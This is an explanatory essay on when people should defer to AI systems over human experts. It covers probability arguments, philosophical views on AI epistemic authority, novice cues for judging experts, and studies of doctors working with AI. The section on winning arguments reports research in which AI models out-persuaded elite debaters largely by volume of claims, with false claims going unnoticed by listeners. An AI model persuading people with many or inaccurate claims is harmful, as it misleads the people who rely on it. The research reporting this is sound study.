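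A system that contradicts itself has made a mistake, but it isn't necessarily worse than people. The chess engine could still beat any human player. Human experts also contradict themselves, and the pathologists often disagreed with their own earlier readings of a biopsy.

Passing the checks proves even less about accuracy. A system that copied the physicians' inflated estimates of pneumonia would pass if the probabilities it gave for having and not having the disease always added up to 100 percent. A more elaborate system could pass while claiming that Napoleon won at Waterloo, if its answers about the rest of the nineteenth century fit that claim. Logic alone can't expose the error, because false claims can be consistent with each other.

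Consistency can still be useful evidence. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The link might weaken if developers trained systems to pass the consistency checks, because it is easier to make two estimates add up to 100 percent than to make them accurate.

### Fields without a checker

A program could settle the historical question of where the seeds came from only because a random number generator leaves an exact trace. For the causes of the First World War, historians can check whether a document exists and whether a system quoted it correctly, but they have no such trace to show how much the document mattered, so they have to judge that themselves. If a system weighs the evidence better than they do, they may see only an interpretation they disagree with.

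In policy, later events can test a system's forecasts, but they rarely show what would have happened under a different law. Consistency checks can help. If a system assesses the same tax plan differently when researchers swap the names of the parties proposing it, the system has made a mistake, and researchers can tell this without knowing which assessment is better.

Philosophers can use Lean to check that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, if someone can state them precisely enough. But most disputes are about whether the premises are true, and a valid proof gives no reason to accept them.

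A system that can solve a Millennium Problem may not be good at history or policy. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Training probably explains part of this gap, since developers can use a program to reward a model for millions of correct proofs, but nobody can do the same for wise advice on foreign policy.

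The gap between a system's knowledge and the experts' is hard to measure. On open-ended tasks, researchers usually have to rely on expert opinion, so a system that had overtaken the experts might look no better than one that had merely learned to agree with them. Historians could get some independent evidence by asking a system to predict what an unopened archive contains, then comparing its answers with the documents later. The comparison would test the system's knowledge of the past, though it wouldn't settle which causes mattered most.

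## When should a person trust the system over an expert?

A doctor sees no tumour on a patient's scan, and an AI system classifies the same scan as showing one. The patient can't read scans, so she has to decide which to believe. If the system has usually been right in disagreements like this, she should believe it, though with less confidence than if the doctor had agreed. But most patients have never seen a record of such disagreements and couldn't easily tell whether it applies to them.

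### The track-record argument

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that someone who recognises an epistemic authority should replace her own reasons with its judgment, not just add the judgment to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this view, called pre-emption, to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out the main argument for extending it to AI systems. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always adopting its answer, because balancing that answer against your own reasons will only lower your accuracy toward your own level.

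Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions. The doctor will be right 90 times if she always adopts the system's answer, but only about 80 times if she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

But a doctor doesn't choose at random which answers to override. If she overrides the system ten times and is right in six of those cases, she gains six answers and loses four, which brings her total to 92 correct answers. Overriding improves her total whenever she is right more than half the time she does it. That is difficult, because she is right in only about seven of the 34 disagreements. The track-record argument is therefore a good reason not to override the system on a hunch, but it doesn't rule out overriding it when she has specific evidence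 of a mistake.

### What a disagreement is worth

In this example, the system is right and the doctor wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent of questions. The doctor is right and the system wrong on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 percent. When they disagree, the system is therefore right 27/34 of the time, or about 79 percent. In general, if the system's accuracy is *a* and the doctor's is *d*, the figure is

*a*(1 − *d*) / (*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *a*)).

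When the doctor and the system disagree, the system's answer is still more likely to be right, but confidence in it should fall from 90 to 79 percent. When they agree, confidence should rise to 95 percent. A doctor who completely replaced her own opinion with the system's would stay at 90 percent in both situations. If an operation is worth its risks only when the diagnosis is at least 85 percent certain, she would operate in some cases of disagreement where she should have ordered another test.

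The result changes if the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks.

| Questions both get wrong, out of 100 | Disagreements | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 (independent errors) | 34 | 79% | 95% |
| 5 | 30 | 83% | 93% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 88% |

The more errors the system and the doctor share, the safer it is to side with the system when they disagree, and the weaker the evidence that they are right when they agree. In the last row, the doctor makes every mistake the system makes and 20 more, so she never catches one of its errors.

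These percentages also average over two kinds of disagreement, and the system may be right much more often in one than in the other. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour, and that the system and the doctor are each as accurate on those scans as on the rest. The system will report a tumour that the doctor doesn't in 27 patients who have one and 693 who don't, so it is right in only about 4 percent of these disagreements. When the doctor reports a tumour and the system doesn't, the system is right over 99 percent of the time. A 4 percent chance of a tumour may still justify a second scan, but the system's 90 percent accuracy doesn't mean that the patient probably has one.

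The answer can reverse when the system is used on unfamiliar kinds of data. If the system is right only 60 percent of the time on images from an unfamiliar scanner, and the doctor is still right 70 percent of the time, the system is right in 39 percent of their disagreements. Its accuracy on its usual scans is then no reason to prefer it. This is the generality problem again, since the same diagnosis belongs to several classes with different success rates.

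### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange rejects pre-emption, the practice of setting aside one's own reasons in favor of an authority's verdict, when the authority is an AI system. One standard objection is that an authority may have overlooked something the layperson knows. Lange thinks this danger is greater with AI, because a system's impressive record encourages people to assume that it has already considered everything. Another objection is that people may be unable to free themselves from a bad authority, and an AI system that also selects what they read could make this harder. If a system gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who sets her own reasons aside has none left.

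Lange adds that AI systems' failures are hard to spot because the systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt and their reasoning isn't accessible. This claim is too broad for current language models, which often write out their reasoning and sometimes decline to answer, though their confident wording doesn't reliably indicate accuracy.

On Lange's alternative, the total evidence view, a system's output is one reason among others. It can be a very weighty one, and a user should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable. But she should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

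- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been shown to work.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The unfamiliar scanner is an example of the first. The third doesn't apply to the doctor, because her 70 percent accuracy is too far below the system's 90 percent. It would apply to a second system that is also right 90 percent of the time and makes independent errors. If the two systems disagree, their answers cancel out, and the answer the doctor supports is 70 percent likely to be right.

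The fourth situation is probably the most common in a clinic. The doctor may know that the patient has a metal clip from an earlier operation, which could look like something else on a scan. Lange suggests that the doctor can give the system this information and ask again, or weigh it herself. The risk is that people can nearly always think of something a system didn't consider. A hospital could guard against this by recording the reason for each override and checking later how often the doctor was right. If doctors are right in 70 percent of overrides when they cite a patient's history, but in only 20 percent when they cite a general impression, the hospital knows which reason to accept.

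In ordinary cases, Lange's rule and pre-emption lead to the same answer, because Lange's user also defers unless one of the four conditions holds. The two rules differ in how confident the user should be and whether she has to keep thinking about the case. Lange hopes that continuing to think will keep experts from losing their skills. This matters because a doctor whose accuracy had sunk to 50 percent on yes-or-no questions would be as likely to agree with the system when it was wrong as when it was right, so her opinion would add nothing. But Lange has no measurements showing that the rule preserves skills, and a doctor who defers in most cases might still get out of practice.

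Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for deference, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice failures. Narrow systems for reading medical images come closest.

### Expert, authority or instrument?

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate its predictions, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities that it lacks. According to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, the three philosophers allow AI systems only a weak authority in certain contexts. They think people should instead trust the combination of a system and a person who has made it part of her own way of working, and that this pair can be both an expert and an authority.

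Rico Hauswald argues that there can be artificial epistemic authorities. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald starts from the sources to which people already defer. Some of these have no beliefs or don't give testimony, so Hauswald defines authority without requiring either, which allows AI systems to qualify. Bell doubts that redefining the word helps much. He would keep the human concepts and treat an AI system as if it were a person giving testimony, using the comparison as a scientist uses a model and watching for where it fails.

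Researchers disagree about whether people can trust an opaque AI system in the way that patients trust specialists whose reasoning they can't follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, Boisseau rejects this analogy. She denies that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust just because both are somewhat opaque. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert, and they argue that Boisseau's objections to this fail. They also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

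Boisseau is right that the two kinds of opacity differ. A specialist's reasoning may be obscure to her patient, but as Lange points out, other specialists share her framework and can reconstruct some of it. They can also hold her responsible for a bad decision. Koskinen (2023) notes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers generally think trust, as opposed to mere reliance, is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. By that standard, a patient can rely on an AI system but can't trust it, although she may be able to trust the hospital that chose it.

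Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, object on different grounds. They argue that medical AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice because it finds correlations, whereas medicine looks for causes. The distinction matters most for treatment. Suppose doctors give an effective drug only to the sickest patients. A system trained on hospital records could correctly predict that patients on the drug will die more often, and a doctor who took this as advice to stop prescribing it would do harm. The objection is weaker for diagnosis, where the question is often just whether a tumour is there. It doesn't apply to treatment advice that has been tested in a randomised trial, since the trial measures the advice's effects.

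Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that even saying people mistake a system for an expert presupposes that the system could in principle deserve trust. But people have good reason to rely on thermometers, which aren't experts either. If a patient only wants to know whether she has a tumour, the system's record on comparable patients matters more than whether it counts as an expert. That question matters more when she needs an explanation, or when her case is unlike any in the record and only an understanding of the disease would help.

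Part of the disagreement also comes from treating authority as all or nothing. Lange follows the philosopher Christoph Jäger, who defines authority as relative to a particular person, field and purpose. A system could therefore be an authority for the patient but not for her radiologist. It could also be an authority on whether a scan shows a tumour, but not on whether an 85-year-old should have surgery.

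### How a novice can choose

Most people can't apply Lange's four conditions without help, because they don't know the limits of a system's field or what evidence it missed. Goldman analysed a similar problem, in which a novice hears two human experts contradict each other and has no opinions of her own in the field that she can use to judge between them. Bell observes that people now have the same problem with rival AI systems. Goldman examines five cues the novice could use.

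A novice can first look at the experts' arguments. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a less reliable sign, because good debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

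She can also ask what other experts think, but a large number of them is not always better evidence than one. If *H* is the claim in question and *X* and *Y* are the events that two experts believe it, the strength of their combined support is

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The second factor measures what *Y* adds. If the second expert is a guru's disciple who believes whatever the first one says, the factor equals 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true if he follows the first expert only 80 percent of the time, as long as he does so equally often whether the claim is true or false. If a novice with no initial opinion hears a yes from a source that is right 90 percent of the time, she should be 90 percent confident. A yes from a second, independent source of the same quality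 would raise her confidence to nearly 99 percent, but a yes from a second copy of the same AI model that always gives the same answer as the first would leave it at 90.

Credentials are a third cue. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree confirm that its holder has learned the field's methods and basic facts. A licensing exam score is a weaker credential for a language model than for a doctor, who has also had years of supervised practice.

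The experts' interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those paid for by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than people because they work without economic pressure. But the companies that train them and publish their test scores are under a lot of economic pressure, so a novice should give more weight to an independent test than to a developer's own.

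Goldman considers past track records perhaps the best cue for deciding which expert to trust. Novices can easily check many of an expert's answers later, even if they can't judge them when they are given. In his example, hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject, especially if each question had many possible answers. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the car starts after the repair.

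Track records have limits too. Goldman admits that a juror can't investigate how often each expert witness has been right. He also thinks that proven experts can pass on their credibility to the people they train. Assuming the same of AI systems is less safe, because a company's new model may make mistakes that its old one didn't. And if the company chooses which successes to announce, the novice sees only a selected part of the track record.

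### Why winning an argument is weak evidence

An AI system can do very well on the first of Goldman's cues without deserving to be believed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either a debater or an AI model, and weren't told which. The debaters had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best, had been paid for about eight hours of research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

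The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, with a 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 6.1. Both argued for the same proposals, so the models' advantage can't have come from being on the right side.

Most of the AI models' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much the models wrote. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

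The researchers also counted the factual claims in the conversations. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much listeners' views changed, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Thirteen group averages are too few to read much into that difference. More worryingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

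The questions were political, and the debaters were experts in arguing rather than in the policies. A doctor might argue better about a disease she treats every week, particularly with a patient who already trusts her. The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model won 51.2 percent of its formal debates with human experts and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. A novice who judges by presentation would therefore favour the model even when its case was no better.

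Even reading a model's reasoning may not help a patient decide whether to trust it over her doctor. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that written-out reasoning encourages people to see a model as superior and defer to it. If waiting is safe, she would do better to ask both the doctor and the system for a prediction she can check herself, such as whether a lump will grow within three months.

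### Doctors with systems

The patient may not have to choose, because her doctor can use the system. In the example of the 100 questions, at least one of the two is right on 97, so a doctor who could always tell which of them was right would beat the system by seven points. Real teams usually fall well short of this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. We would expect this if people often override a system without being able to tell when it is wrong. However, most of the experiments are older than today's models.

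*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found a similar problem in medicine. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, and those with only their usual references scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The official hurricane forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, but they still predicted storms' paths less accurately than the model did. The Swedish mammography trial can't show whether its radiologists improved on the AI, because nobody tested the AI alone.

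To learn when a person should trust the system over an expert, researchers need to test the person, the system and the two together on the same cases. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call tests of people working with AI "centaur evaluations". They suggest having many people do a writing or coding task with different models and comparing the results. This would directly measure qualities such as helpfulness, which matter only when someone uses the system. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing systems alone steers developers toward replacing people, and that testing people and systems together would encourage developers to build systems that complement people.

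Testing people and a system together costs more than testing the system alone. The results depend on who takes part and how well they know the system, and may be out of date by the time a new model appears. But without such tests, a hospital can choose the wrong system. Suppose one system is right 92 percent of the time alone and 88 percent with the hospital's doctors, who override it too often. Another is right 90 percent of the time alone and 94 percent with the doctors, because it marks the cases in which it is likely to be wrong. The first would score higher on any benchmark that tests systems alone, but the hospital's patients would be better off with the second.
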